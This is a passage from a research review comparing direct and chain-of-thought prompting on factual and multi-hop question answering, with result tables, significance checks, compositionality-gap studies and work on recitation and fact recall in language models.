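The 0.7-point gap on HotpotQA is much smaller than the scoring error. Yao and colleagues read 50 chain-of-thought replies that exact match had marked wrong, and 28% of them had a right answer that did not match the label precisely. If that sample is typical, exact match rejected correct answers on about 20% of all the questions. They did not check the plain answers in the same way, so the true gap could be larger or reversed.

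Khot, Sabharwal and colleagues (2022) ran the most careful of these experiments, reported in an appendix to *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions*. They included a condition with no retrieval to see how far parametric knowledge alone would go. They tested 500 random questions from each of three multi-hop sets, HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue, and scored the answers by F1. A typical 2WikiMultihopQA question asks when the director of a certain film died. MuSiQue questions can require longer chains, such as naming the castle in the city where the performer of a certain album was born.

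Unlike the other papers, they also varied the exemplars for closed-book questions. They wrote out reasoning for 20 questions per dataset and drew three groups of 15 from them. With code-davinci-002, reasoning raised the average score by 6.5 points on HotpotQA, 2.7 on 2WikiMultihopQA and 6.2 on MuSiQue. With Flan-T5-XXL, an instruction-tuned Google model with 11 billion parameters, it lowered the averages by 2.4, 1.0 and 3.4 points respectively.

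The Flan-T5 losses are hard to interpret. Its two prompts differed in their instructions as well as their exemplars, since one of them told the model to reason step by step. Khot and colleagues chose that wording to match the format of Flan-T5's training. The prompts for code-davinci-002 differed only in the reasoning. The scoring script also treated the whole reply as the answer if it did not contain the phrase "answer is". F1 penalizes extra words, so a small model that reasoned sensibly but omitted that phrase would get a low score.

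Code-davinci-002 shows an even larger gain on a fourth dataset in the paper, IIRC, where its score rises from 40.9 to 52.1. Every IIRC question comes with a passage, so this isn't a closed-book result.

### The results side by side

The table shows results for PaLM 540B, the two OpenAI models and Flan-T5-XXL. The scores are accuracy, except on the multi-hop sets, where Wang and colleagues and Yao and colleagues used exact match and Khot and colleagues used F1. If a paper gives no question count, the table lists the size of the public question set, marked with an asterisk.

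| Study and model | Exemplars | Question set | Questions | Plain → reasoning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, PaLM | One set | Sports | Not given | 80.5 → 95.4 | +14.9 |
| | | StrategyQA | About 2,300* | 68.6 → 77.8 | +9.2 |
| | | CommonsenseQA | 1,221* | 78.1 → 79.9 | +1.8 |
| Same study, text-davinci-002 | One set | Sports | Not given | 69.6 → 82.4 | +12.8 |
| | | StrategyQA | About 2,300* | 65.9 → 65.4 | −0.5 |
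| | | CommonsenseQA | 1,221* | 79.5 → 73.5 | −6.0 |
| Wang and colleagues, PaLM | One set | HotpotQA | 1,000 | 27.1 → 28.9 | +1.8 |
| | | BoolQ | 3,270* | 71.3 → 74.2 | +2.9 |
| | | OpenBookQA | 500* | 84.4 → 86.4 | +2.0 |
| | | ARC, easy | 2,376* | 95.9 → 95.3 | −0.6 |
| | | ARC, hard | 1,172* | 87.1 → 85.2 | −1.9 |
| Same study, code-davinci-002 | One set | BoolQ | 3,270* | 69.9 → 73.5 | +3.6 |
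| | | OpenBookQA | 500* | 81.4 → 80.4 | −1.0 |
| | | ARC, hard | 1,172* | 85.9 → 83.6 | −2.3 |
| Wang, Sun and colleagues, text-davinci-002 | One set | BoolQ | Not given | 53.6 → 55.0 | +1.4 |
| | | OpenBookQA | Not given | 76.6 → 73.0 | −3.6 |
| | | ARC, hard | Not given | 68.2 → 69.9 | +1.7 |
| Yao and colleagues, PaLM | One set of 6 | HotpotQA | Not given | 28.7 → 29.4 | +0.7 |
| | One set of 3 | FEVER | Not given | 57.1 → 56.3 | −0.8 |
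| Khot and colleagues, code-davinci-002 | Three sets of 15 | HotpotQA | 500 | 41.0 → 47.5 | +6.5 |
| | | 2WikiMultihopQA | 500 | 38.5 → 41.2 | +2.7 |
| | | MuSiQue | 500 | 19.0 → 25.2 | +6.2 |
| Same study, Flan-T5-XXL | Three sets of 15 | HotpotQA | 500 | 25.3 → 22.9 | −2.4 |
| | | 2WikiMultihopQA | 500 | 32.7 → 31.7 | −1.0 |
| | | MuSiQue | 500 | 13.7 → 10.3 | −3.4 |

Every row compares scores based on one answer per question from each type of prompt. Voting over many sampled reasoning traces raised several of these scores further, but the rows exclude those results.

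### Which differences are too small to trust

None of these papers reports how often the two prompts disagreed, so readers can run McNemar's test only on the worst case, as with the Bamboogle scores in the previous section. On BoolQ, PaLM got 28.7% of the questions wrong with plain exemplars and 25.8% wrong with reasoning. If it never got the same question wrong both times, the prompts disagreed on 54.5% of the 3,270 questions, or about 1,782, which is the maximum possible. PaLM got about 95 more questions right with reasoning, so the statistic is at least 95² / 1,782, or about 5.1, and *p* is at most about 0.025.

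By this worst-case reckoning, the following differences are larger than luck in the choice of questions would explain:

- the sports gain on PaLM, which would pass even if the test had only 100 questions
- the StrategyQA gain on PaLM, even with the lower of the two published scores
- the BoolQ gains on PaLM and code-davinci-002
- the CommonsenseQA losses on text-davinci-002 and code-davinci-002

The HotpotQA gain reported by Wang and colleagues is not shown to be statistically significant. Reasoning got 18 more questions right out of 1,000, which would be significant only if the two prompts disagreed on at most 84 questions. For that, PaLM would have had to get about 238 of the 271 questions it answered correctly without reasoning right with reasoning too. This is possible, but the paper doesn't show it. The 0.7-point gain reported by Yao and colleagues is weaker still. If their two prompts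 disagreed on 16% of questions, it would take about 12,500 questions to distinguish a gain of that size from chance. The two results agree in direction, but they come from the same model and dataset, so they count as less than two independent confirmations.

Most of the differences on multiple-choice science questions are also too small to distinguish from chance. OpenBookQA has 500 test questions, so PaLM's 2.0-point gain is ten questions and code-davinci-002's 1.0-point loss is five. Even if reasoning lost five questions and gained none, an exact version of the test would give a *p* of about 0.06. On the hard part of ARC, the net losses are 22 questions for PaLM and 27 for code-davinci-002, which could be luck, depending on how much the errors under the two prompts overlap. The third model gained, so it would be rash to conclude from these rows that reasoning hurts on science questions.

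Khot and colleagues report F1, which awards partial credit, so their gains need a different treatment. Across the three exemplar sets, the HotpotQA scores had standard deviations of 1.1 points without reasoning and 0.4 with it, so a gap of 6.5 points is well outside the spread. That spread probably understates the variation, however, because each set drew 15 exemplars from the same 20 questions, so any two sets share at least ten, and every set was tested on the same 500 questions. I still expect the gains on HotpotQA and MuSiQue to hold up, but the 2.7-point gain on 2WikiMultihopQA amounts to about 13 full answers and could easily be chance.

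The difference between 6.5 points here and 1.8 in Wang and colleagues is hard to interpret because the two experiments used different models, metrics, and numbers of exemplars (15 against four).

### Why yes/no questions with several steps gained most

The largest gains are on sports understanding and StrategyQA, which both ask yes/no questions that need more than one fact to answer. The yes/no format can't explain the gains, because PaLM gained only 2.9 points on BoolQ, which has the same format. BoolQ questions come from people seeking information, and many of them need only one fact.

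The yes/no form actually hides some of the gain. Suppose that a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and tosses a coin on the rest. Its score is then

score = *k* + (1 − *k*) / 2

so that *k* = 2 × score − 1. On this rough model, PaLM's share of known answers rose from 61% to 91% on sports, from 37% to 56% on StrategyQA and from 43% to 48% on BoolQ. A point gained on a yes/no test is worth about two on a test where guessing earns nothing.

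Needing several steps isn't enough to explain the gain either, since HotpotQA also requires them and PaLM barely gained there. The difference is most likely how well the model knows the separate facts. A large model has read many times that Joao Moutinho plays soccer and that the NFC is part of American football. With a plain prompt, it has to combine the two facts before it writes anything, because its first word is already the answer. With reasoning, it can write down each fact and then compare them. A HotpotQA question often depends on an obscure film or a minor official. If the model never learned the fact about that film or official, it can only guess when it writes out the steps.

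Sports understanding also has the advantage that nearly every question can be solved the same way. The model finds the athlete's sport, finds the sport that the action belongs to, and checks whether they match. A few worked exemplars show the whole procedure. StrategyQA questions need a different plan each time (whether a pear would sink, or whether Leonardo da Vinci trained Jackson Pollock), so exemplars can show only the general habit of looking for relevant facts, and the gain was smaller.

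The procedure can give a wrong answer when one of its facts is wrong. Asked whether "Nazem Kadri was out at home" is plausible, the largest LaMDA model correctly identified Kadri as a hockey player, but then wrote that being out at home is part of hockey and answered yes. The model can also reach the right answer after a false step, and Wei and colleagues warn that this is much more likely on yes/no and multiple-choice questions than in arithmetic. The higher scores therefore don't prove that the facts in the traces were correct.

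CommonsenseQA questions have no intermediate fact for the model to write down. Asked what a dog needs besides water and nourishment, LaMDA wrote that the answer must be something a dog needs, which repeats the question, and then that only "bone" qualified. The intended answer was "lots of attention". Wei and colleagues suggest that chains of thought help most when a task takes several steps, the model is large, and plain prompting improves little as models grow. CommonsenseQA does not meet the last condition. PaLM's score there with plain prompting rose from 19.8% to 78.1% between the smallest and largest versions, while on StrategyQA it rose only from 55.6% to 68.6%.

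This account does not explain why text-davinci-002 gained nothing on StrategyQA from the same reasoning exemplars as PaLM, when the two models had nearly the same score with plain exemplars.

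## Questions that join several facts

PaLM probably gained less from reasoning exemplars on HotpotQA than on StrategyQA because it could recall fewer of the facts needed. A tester can check this kind of explanation by asking the model each component question separately. The results show how often the model recalls each fact, and how often it recalls both but still gets the full question wrong.

### Knowing both facts and missing the answer

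Answering "What is the capital of Hamlet's country?" takes two facts: Hamlet's country is Denmark, and Denmark's capital is Copenhagen. Denmark is the bridge entity, the answer to the first question and the subject of the second. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three small models on 20 chains like this one. Qwen3-1.7B answered all 40 single questions correctly, but only 12 of the 20 joined questions in one phrasing and 14 in another. The other two models, with about a billion parameters each, missed at most one of the single questions and answered 11 or 12 of the joined ones correctly. In a typical wrong answer, the model gave the bridge entity, "Denmark", instead of its capital.

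Press, Zhang and colleagues named this failure in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (2022). The compositionality gap, as Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, describe it, is the share of two-hop questions that a model gets wrong among those whose component facts it can recall:

gap = (both facts right, joined question wrong) / (both facts right)

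On the first phrasing, Qwen3-1.7B has a gap of 8/20, or 40%. The denominator includes only questions whose facts the model knows, so the gap can stay the same while accuracy rises. A model that learns more single facts will answer more HotpotQA questions even if it is no better at joining them.

Press and colleagues tested the GPT-3 family on questions about celebrities and encyclopedic knowledge. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, repeated the measurement on newer models with shorter prompts. Each prompt had ten exemplars showing only an input and an output, such as a book's title and its author's year of birth, and the model had to supply the output for a new input. This is few-shot direct prompting, made harder because the model must also infer the task from the exemplars.

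| Comparison | Compositionality gap (%) |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters | 72 → 39 |
| OLMo 2, from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters | 74 → 49 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 (a reasoning model) | 41 → 31 |
| GPT-4o → o4-mini (a reasoning model) | 49 → 18 |

Larger models had smaller gaps, but each increase in size narrowed the gap less than the one before, and the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 did no better than the 70-billion-parameter one. The reasoning models, which could write up to 2,000 tokens before answering, had smaller gaps than ordinary models of the same generation. That improvement comes from trained reasoning, since the exemplars contained no reasoning.

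These percentages pool 100 examples from each of four tasks, and only two of the tasks are factual (finding the birth year of a book's author, and the capital of the country that contains a given park). The other two are translating a word's antonym into Spanish and adding 100 to a number, then doubling the result. The gap also varied widely by task, from 20% to 100% across the full set of 18 tasks for the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3, so any single figure depends on both the model and the questions.

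### Two lookups in one pass

A language model processes its input through a stack of layers, each working on the representation produced by the layer below, and predicts the next token at the top. If a prompt reads "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is" and the next word has to be the answer, the model has one pass through the stack to find it. It must first identify the performer as John Lennon, then look up his spouse in a higher layer. If the model stores the fact about Lennon's marriage only in layers below the point where it identifies him, it can't look up that fact in the same pass.

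Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for this sequence in six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They built 82,020 two-hop prompts from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They then took internal representations from one layer at a time and inserted each into a second prompt that led the model to describe what the representation encoded. In the 40-layer LLaMA 2 13B, on questions that the model answered correctly, the bridge first became readable around layer 8 on average and the final answer around layer 17. The method is approximate, and in correct and incorrect cases alike, it recovered the bridge from the words that describe it only 41% to 78% of the time, depending on the model.

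The experimenters then took prompts on which a model knew both facts but failed the joined question. They copied a representation from a later layer back into an earlier one and let the pass continue, so the model ran through some of its layers a second time. For 32% to 66% of the failures, some choice of layers produced the right answer. This is an upper limit on what the method could fix, because the experimenters knew the answer and counted a success if any pair of layers worked. A 40-layer model has 780 pairs, so some of the successes may be luck. Still, the result is good evidence that many failures occur in models that have the necessary fact but identify the entity linking the two facts too late to use it.

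*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) measured the two lookups separately in LLaMA-2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. To test the first, the researchers changed a prompt about the mother of the singer of "Thriller" to one about the singer of "Superstition" and checked whether the internal signal for Stevie Wonder grew. It did in about 70% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. To test the second, they artificially strengthened that signal and checked whether the model's answer moved closer to the one it gives when asked about Stevie Wonder's mother by name. It did in about 60% of cases. Both effects occurred together in about 40% of cases, compared with 25% by chance.

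The first lookup improved clearly with model size, but the second hardly changed. If larger models are mainly better at identifying the bridge, the gap should shrink for a while and then level off, as it did in Llama 3. Results also varied widely by question type. For up to 23% of the 52 types, both effects appeared together more than 80% of the time.

Models don't always retrieve the bridge entity on the way to an answer. Khandelwal and Pavlick found a clear internal trace of the antonym when Llama 3 (3B) translated a word's antonym into Spanish. They found no trace of the director when it correctly gave the birth year of a film's director, so it seems to have gone straight from the film to the year. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) also questions whether the lookups line up with the layers as neatly as the two-stage account assumes.

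Writing out the bridge entity avoids the problem in either case. Once "John Lennon" is in the text, the model processes the name as input from the first layer, so it can use every layer for the second lookup.

### Facts that no text has joined before

Success on real questions can overstate how well a model joins facts. Many web pages mention the Eiffel Tower and Paris together, so a model can name the capital of the Eiffel Tower's country without identifying the country as France. To rule this out, Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", placed in separate documents. They then asked the models in which city Russ's spouse was born.

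The models recalled the single facts almost perfectly. They did well on the question that joined those facts when they wrote the spouse's name first, but no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. Both prompts contained 20 exemplars, which wrote out the intermediate step in one condition and gave only the answer in the other. The test is therefore close to a direct comparison of exemplars with and without reasoning, but not an exact one, because the fine-tuning had also included step-by-step and immediate answers about other invented couples.

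Layer order can't be the whole explanation. If models spread facts evenly across layers, the two facts would be in the right order about half the time, so accuracy should be near 50% rather than near zero. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order in Llama 3 8B by teaching the marriages only to lower layers and the birthplaces to higher ones, and the model still failed. They suggest a second obstacle. Learning "Russ is married to Hay" teaches the model to produce "Hay" as an output, while learning Hay's birthplace teaches it to respond to "Hay" as an input, and the internal form that suits one use may not suit the other. Writing the name out removes this obstacle too, because the model then reads its own output as input.

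Models did better when the invented facts appeared in the same training document or together in the prompt, or when one of the two facts was real. After learning that a fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala, Llama 3 8B could sometimes say directly who created her favorite language. Over 17 sets of such facts, it recalled the invented fact more than 99% of the time and the real one about 65% of the time, and it answered about 20% of the joined questions. If the two recall rates are independent, it knew both facts for about 64% of the questions, which puts the gap near 70%. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) describes a similar failure on questions such as "What is the birthday of X's friend?", where the friend could be any of 100,000 people. For people in its held-out group, models that answered both single questions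 correctly rarely answered the joined one.

The second step can be a simple judgement about a stored fact. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained models on made-up biographies and then asked questions such as whether Anya was born in an even month. Models that could give everyone's birth month still failed after 25,000 practice questions, unless they wrote the month before judging it. Practice with written reasoning did not improve their answers without it. On comparisons, such as which of two people attended the higher-ranked university, accuracy with 100 possible options was barely above guessing even after 2.5 million practice questions.

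Allen-Zhu and Li contrast this with arithmetic on numbers in the prompt. GPT-4 could tell whether the sum of two small numbers was even without writing the sum, but in 2023 and again in May 2024 it failed on similar questions about celebrities' birthdays. Models seem to have difficulty using a fact in the same pass that retrieves it. This is relevant to StrategyQA questions like the one about the pear, which require a comparison as well as a fact. It also means that written reasoning can help with a question that depends on only one obscure fact.

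### A two-hop calculation

The gain from writing the bridge should depend on how often the model gets each fact right. Suppose that it names the bridge correctly for 80% of the questions and, given the right bridge, recalls the second fact for 75% of them. A written chain is then correct for

0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60

of the questions. With a compositionality gap of 40%, about what Qwen3-1.7B showed on the 20 chains, the direct prompt answers only 60% of the questions whose facts the model knows:

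0.60 × (1 − 0.40) = 0.36

The written chain is 24 percentage points more accurate than the direct prompt. If the questions concern obscure films and the model names the bridge correctly for only 40% of them, the chain's accuracy falls to 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.30 and the direct prompt's to 0.18.

But a direct answer can also be right without the bridge. Some models complete "The spouse of *Imagine* is" with "Yoko Ono", although the prompt mentions no performer, and Biran and colleagues removed such cases from their data. Suppose that when a model fails to join the facts, association still gives it the right answer 17% of the time. The direct prompt then scores

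0.18 + 0.17 × (1 − 0.18) ≈ 0.32

which beats the chain's 0.30. A chain has less chance of such luck because it has already committed itself to a name.

| Share of questions right | Bridge recalled 80% of the time | Bridge recalled 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Written chain | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Direct, joining facts only | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Direct, with guesses by association | 0.47 | 0.32 |

In general, let *c* be the share of questions for which the model knows both facts, *g* the gap and *a* the success rate of guesses by association. The chain scores *c*, and the direct prompt scores (1 − *g*)*c* + *a*(1 − (1 − *g*)*c*). They are equal when

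*c* = *a* / (1 − (1 − *g*)(1 − *a*))

With a gap of 40% and a guessing rate of 17%, the break-even level of knowledge is about 0.34. Reasoning exemplars would lower the score below that level and raise it above. These numbers are invented, but a tester can estimate the real ones on a few hundred questions by asking for the bridge, asking the second question with the bridge filled in, and asking the whole question directly.

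The calculation assumes that a model makes no further mistakes once the facts are written out. Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) give some support for this in *ImplicitHop*. They asked three large open models, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, to follow chains of Wikidata facts with their trained reasoning turned off. When the prompt stated the facts under invented names, mixed with those of 16 decoy chains, all three models joined two facts every time and three facts at least 94% of the time. A reasoning trace likewise puts its facts in the text that the model is reading. Smaller models may be worse at this. A later paper in Allen-Zhu and Li's series, *Physics of Language Models* (2026), tested models of up to 8 billion parameters on a two-hop question about birth years with all the facts in seven short sentences, and most of them scored close to the one-in-three rate of random guessing. However,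 they had to answer at once, whereas a written chain would have split the question into two easier ones.

The calculation also treats all the questions as equally hard. A model that can name a film's lead actor can probably answer more questions about that actor than about an average one, so the true share of questions with both facts right may exceed the product of the two averages.

Bamboogle should suit written reasoning because a web search does not return its paired facts together, which leaves a model little chance to answer by association. In the closed-book baselines of *Search-R1*, which probably used no exemplars, reasoning raised the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 20 correct answers out of 125 to 54, a far larger gain than on HotpotQA. The gain is convincing despite the small test. In the least favorable case, where no question was answered correctly under both prompts,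 McNemar's statistic is 34² / 74, or about 15.6, with *p* below 0.001.

Press and colleagues also proposed a more structured reasoning exemplar called self-ask. Each exemplar contains a series of follow-up questions, each answered before the next, that lead to the answer to the original question. For the Corliss Archer question, the first follow-up would be who played Corliss Archer in *Kiss and Tell* (Shirley Temple), and the second would be which government position Shirley Temple held (Chief of Protocol).

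An ordinary chain of thought also writes the bridge, so the calculation implies a limit on how much self-ask can add. Self-ask can help where an ordinary chain would have skipped the bridge, or where the model answers a plainly worded question better than it completes a sentence it is halfway through writing. It also makes errors easier to find, because a person can check the answer to each follow-up question separately.

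### Recent models without written steps

If models learned to join facts in a single pass, writing out the intermediate fact would no longer help. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, tested whether they can do this in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (2026), where models had to reply with only the answer. The questions chain facts through numbers, as in "Who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in (1900 + the atomic number of rubidium)?" Rubidium is element 37, and the 1937 prize went to Roger Martin du Gard. It is very unlikely that a web page links the metal to the novelist, and always giving the most common answer scores under 5%.

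GPT-4 correctly answered 9.7% of the two-fact questions and 3.9% of the three-fact ones. For two newer models, Greenblatt also added the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question as filler.

| Correct answers (%) | Two facts | Two facts, with filler | Three facts | Three facts, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17 | 31 | 5 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46 | 60 | 18 | 34 |

The filler contains no information, so these models must be using the extra positions for computation that they never write down. Repeating the question several times worked about as well. Rows of dots did almost nothing for the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA on sports questions in 2022, so the ability to use filler may be newer.

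The Gemini figures are somewhat uncertain because users can't turn off that model's trained reasoning. Greenblatt wrote the opening of each reply, gave the model 20 exemplars with answers but no reasoning, and counted a reply as wrong if it included any reasoning. Hidden reasoning could still have raised the scores, and Greenblatt put the chance of a significant overestimate at a bit under 10%. The near-chance scores on four-fact questions are some evidence against hidden reasoning, which should have raised those scores too.

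A variation on the test suggests that the hard part is doing lookups in sequence. In 2023 the researcher Leo Gao asked whether models would be able to add the atomic number of uranium to Euler's age at death without written steps by 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both gave the right sum (92 + 76 = 168) in all 128 attempts. A model can look up those two facts in parallel. Gao's harder question asks for the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube (lead, number 82), so the model needs the sum before it can do the last lookup. Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly 80% of the time with filler and 20% without, and Opus 4.5 failed all 128 times. On a larger set of similar questions, Opus 4.5 scored 85.7% on the sums and 7.3% on questions that asked for an element, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 89.0% and 36.0%.

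In October 2026, Detkov and colleagues tested each model only on chains whose every fact it had recalled when asked separately, so its failure rate is the gap. From memory, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron joined two facts 37% to 64% of the time, a gap of 36% to 63%. On chains of four or more facts, they succeeded at most 12% of the time. Accuracy falls much less with length when the model writes out the chain. If a model recalls each of four facts 90% of the time, a written chain is right for 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of questions. Direct prompting that succeeds on 12% of those would answer about 8% of all the questions correctly.

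*Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (Yao, Du and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect slow progress on the longer chains. In small models trained from scratch, the number of layers needed grew in proportion to the number of facts, and the amount of training data needed grew exponentially with that number. Large commercial models are trained differently, so these growth rates may not apply to them.

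The gap between knowing two facts and combining them has narrowed but remains large. Greenblatt's test gives the clearest evidence because it put the same questions to old and new models. Greenblatt confirmed that Opus 4.5 knew 99.7% of the single facts. If the other models knew nearly as many, the gap on two-fact questions fell from about 90% for GPT-4 to 54% for Gemini 3 Pro, or 40% with filler. Progress has been uneven, since Opus 4 did better than its successor, Opus 4.5. Limiting the test to more prominent facts also changed the results, raising Opus 4's accuracy from 31% to 52% and lowering Gemini 3 Pro's from 60% to 53%.

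With its trained reasoning on, Opus 4.5 answered 96.8% of Greenblatt's questions, some of which chain four facts, so worked exemplars could add at most about three percentage points. On multi-hop questions, reasoning exemplars can help more when a model doesn't write out its steps unprompted or when the user has switched its reasoning off, provided the model recalls the separate facts often enough to complete the chain.

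## Questions that turn on a single fact

Several research groups have found that models answer single-fact questions better after writing something first. In some of their experiments worked exemplars prompted the writing, in others an instruction did, and in most of the recent ones the model wrote because of its training. The benefit is easier to explain when a question joins two facts, because the model can name the bridge entity and then look up the second fact separately. A question like "What is the capital of Australia?" has no bridge entity and needs only one lookup, so one might expect writing first only to add chances for error.

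### Exemplars that recite a passage

The nearest thing to a reasoning exemplar for a single-fact question is a recited passage, as with the student who recites pi to find its tenth decimal. Sun and colleagues turned this into a few-shot method with three steps:

1. The prompt shows a few questions, each followed by a passage that contains its answer, and ends with the real question. The model then writes a passage of its own.
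2. A second prompt combines that passage with solved questions and their bare answers, and the model gives a short answer.
3. The program repeats both steps for 20 sampled passages and takes the most common answer.

For Natural Questions, the exemplar passages came from the dataset, which marks the part of a Wikipedia page that answers each question. For TriviaQA, the team composed five passages by hand from Wikipedia. The HotpotQA exemplars contain several numbered passages, so that the second passage can use a name from the first. All the text the model generates comes from its parametric knowledge, so the method stays closed-book.

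Sun and colleagues tested PaLM at 62 billion parameters, code-davinci-002, and two open models, Google's UL2 and Meta's OPT. The table shows exact-match scores with five exemplars, except on HotpotQA, which used four.

| Question set and model | Direct | Recitation, 20 votes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, PaLM 62B | 25.8 | 28.7 | +2.9 |
| Natural Questions, UL2 20B | 10.2 | 14.2 | +4.0 |
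| Natural Questions, OPT 30B | 15.0 | 17.8 | +2.8 |
| Natural Questions, code-davinci-002 | 31.4 | 35.8 | +4.4 |
| TriviaQA, UL2 20B | 48.7 | 53.4 | +4.7 |
| TriviaQA, OPT 30B | 45.9 | 49.0 | +3.1 |
| HotpotQA, PaLM 62B | 20.5 | 26.5 | +6.0 |
| HotpotQA, UL2 20B | 17.0 | 19.0 | +2.0 |
| HotpotQA, OPT 30B | 16.7 | 17.8 | +1.1 |

On TriviaQA, the stronger models gained less from reciting a passage than UL2 and OPT did. Sun and colleagues suspect this is because quiz questions already contain a lot of context, so the passage adds less.

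The team also ran ordinary reasoning exemplars on HotpotQA with 20 votes, which scored 23.7% on PaLM, 17.7% on UL2 and 16.9% on OPT. Recited passages did better on all three models, by 0.9 to 2.7 points, but with 1,024 questions those margins are too small to establish a difference for any one model.

On a sample of Natural Questions, code-davinci-002 scored 35.8% with passages it had recited from memory and 33.2% with the top passage from a keyword search of Wikipedia. UL2, the weaker model, did better with the search passage (16.3%) than with its own (14.2%). Even with the correct passage in the prompt, code-davinci-002 scored only 49.3%, probably in part because answers were graded by exact match.

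### One passage or a vote over many

The direct scores come from one greedy answer and the recitation scores from a vote of 20, so the differences in the table combine the effects of recitation and voting. Sun and colleagues' error analysis lets us separate the two on TriviaQA. In 33.6% of UL2's individual replies, the passage contained the answer and the model gave it. In another 12.1%, the passage lacked the answer but the model was still right. A single recitation was therefore right 45.7% of the time, compared with UL2's direct score of 48.7%. For OPT, the figures are 42.6% and 45.9%.

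So on these two models, reciting one passage made the answers slightly worse than no recitation, but adding the vote made them better. The comparison is a little unfair to recitation, because the 20 passages were random samples and a single passage generated by greedy decoding would probably be more accurate.

Su, Patwary and colleagues (2023), in *Context Generation Improves Open Domain Question Answering*, tried much the same method on a 530-billion-parameter model and reported both stages. In one example, the question was who had a number one hit in the 1980s with "Hold On To The Nights". With plain exemplars, the model answered Ross Bagdasarian. When it wrote three passages first, two were about Richard Marx, the right answer, and one was about Kim Wilde, so Marx won the vote.

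| Exact match (%) | Direct | One written passage | Vote over written passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, UL2 20B | 48.7 | 45.7 | 53.4 |
| TriviaQA, OPT 30B | 45.9 | 42.6 | 49.0 |
| TriviaQA, 530B model | 55.3 | 56.3 | 68.6 |
| Natural Questions, 530B model | 23.0 | 29.5 | 42.0 |
| WebQuestions, 530B model | 23.6 | 28.3 | 41.8 |

The last three rows use eight passages. Voting accounts for most of the gain in each, and for nearly all of it on TriviaQA.

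Neither team ran a vote over direct answers. Yang, Zang and colleagues did, and found that it helped very little. Such a vote mostly returns the model's most likely answer, which greedy decoding already gives, and the same probably applies here. Passages vary more than direct answers. Sun and colleagues point out that the same fact can appear on several Wikipedia pages, as the opening of London Bridge does on "London Bridge" and "March 1973". Several different passages can therefore lead to the right answer, while wrong passages split their votes among different wrong answers.

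The 530B results are less reliable than they look. For each question, Su and colleagues used the ten most similar questions from the dataset's training set, with their passages, as exemplars. Replacing the model's own passage with the one for the most similar training question slightly raised its score on Natural Questions, to 30.8%. Some of those passages may have contained the answer, since public question sets overlap. The vote also scored higher than the correct passage, 42.0% to 36.0%. The model's passages can't contain better facts than the correct one, so part of the gain from voting must come from something else, perhaps a more standard form of answer.

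### Facts that models store but cannot recall

Reciting can help only with facts that a model has stored but fails to produce when asked. Calderon and colleagues set out to count these facts for 13 models, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

Calderon and colleagues test whether a model has encoded a fact by recreating the context in which it probably first appeared in training. The model receives the start of a Wikipedia article, cut off just before the answer. For example, the text on the Scottish band Love and Money stops just before naming the bassist who formed it with three former members of Friends Again, and the model has to supply the name, Bobby Paterson. A second version adds a question about the bassist to the end of the same text. Neither version allows reasoning, because a model that reasons might work out a fact it had never stored.

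Their recall test has four questions, given without the text. Two ask which bassist formed Love and Money with the three musicians, and two ask which band Bobby Paterson formed with them. Each pair has one question close to the article's wording and one in everyday language.

The model answers every question eight times, and a grading model marks the replies. If *g* is the share of right answers among the replies marked right or wrong, then

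- a fact is encoded if *g* > 0.5 on at least one of the two encoding tests
- a fact is known if *g* > 0.5 on all four questions

These two standards are deliberately unequal, which widens the gap between them. Among the facts that GPT-5 had encoded, it passed both questions in the original direction for 82.9% and both reversed questions for 74%, but all four for only about 65%. Someone who asks one question in one direction will see fewer recall failures than the headline figures suggest.

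The table shows the results for nine of the models. The last column matters most for this section. It shows the share of facts that a model knew with reasoning, among those it had encoded but did not know without reasoning.

| Model | Source of reasoning | Encoded (%) | Known without reasoning (%) | Known in either mode (%) | Recovered by reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Training | 98.1 | 72.4 | 87.7 | 58 |
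| GPT-5 | Training | 95.3 | 61.8 | 84.1 | 64 |
| GPT-5.2 | Training | 92.1 | 57.0 | 75.9 | 50 |
| GPT-5 mini | Training | 82.8 | 43.8 | 67.3 | 52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Training | 97.5 | 66.6 | 79.6 | 42 |
| GPT-4.1 | Prompt | 95.6 | 66.1 | 76.7 | 34 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Prompt | 83.8 | 41.5 | 57.3 | 34 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Prompt | 76.4 | 36.8 | 45.8 | 21 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Prompt | 42.9 | 10.5 | 14.6 | 11 |

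The strongest models had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, yet they failed to recall a quarter to a third of them without reasoning. In all the models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly recalled. It recovered at most 20% of those not encoded, which suggests that it mostly retrieves stored facts and only occasionally derives or guesses new ones.

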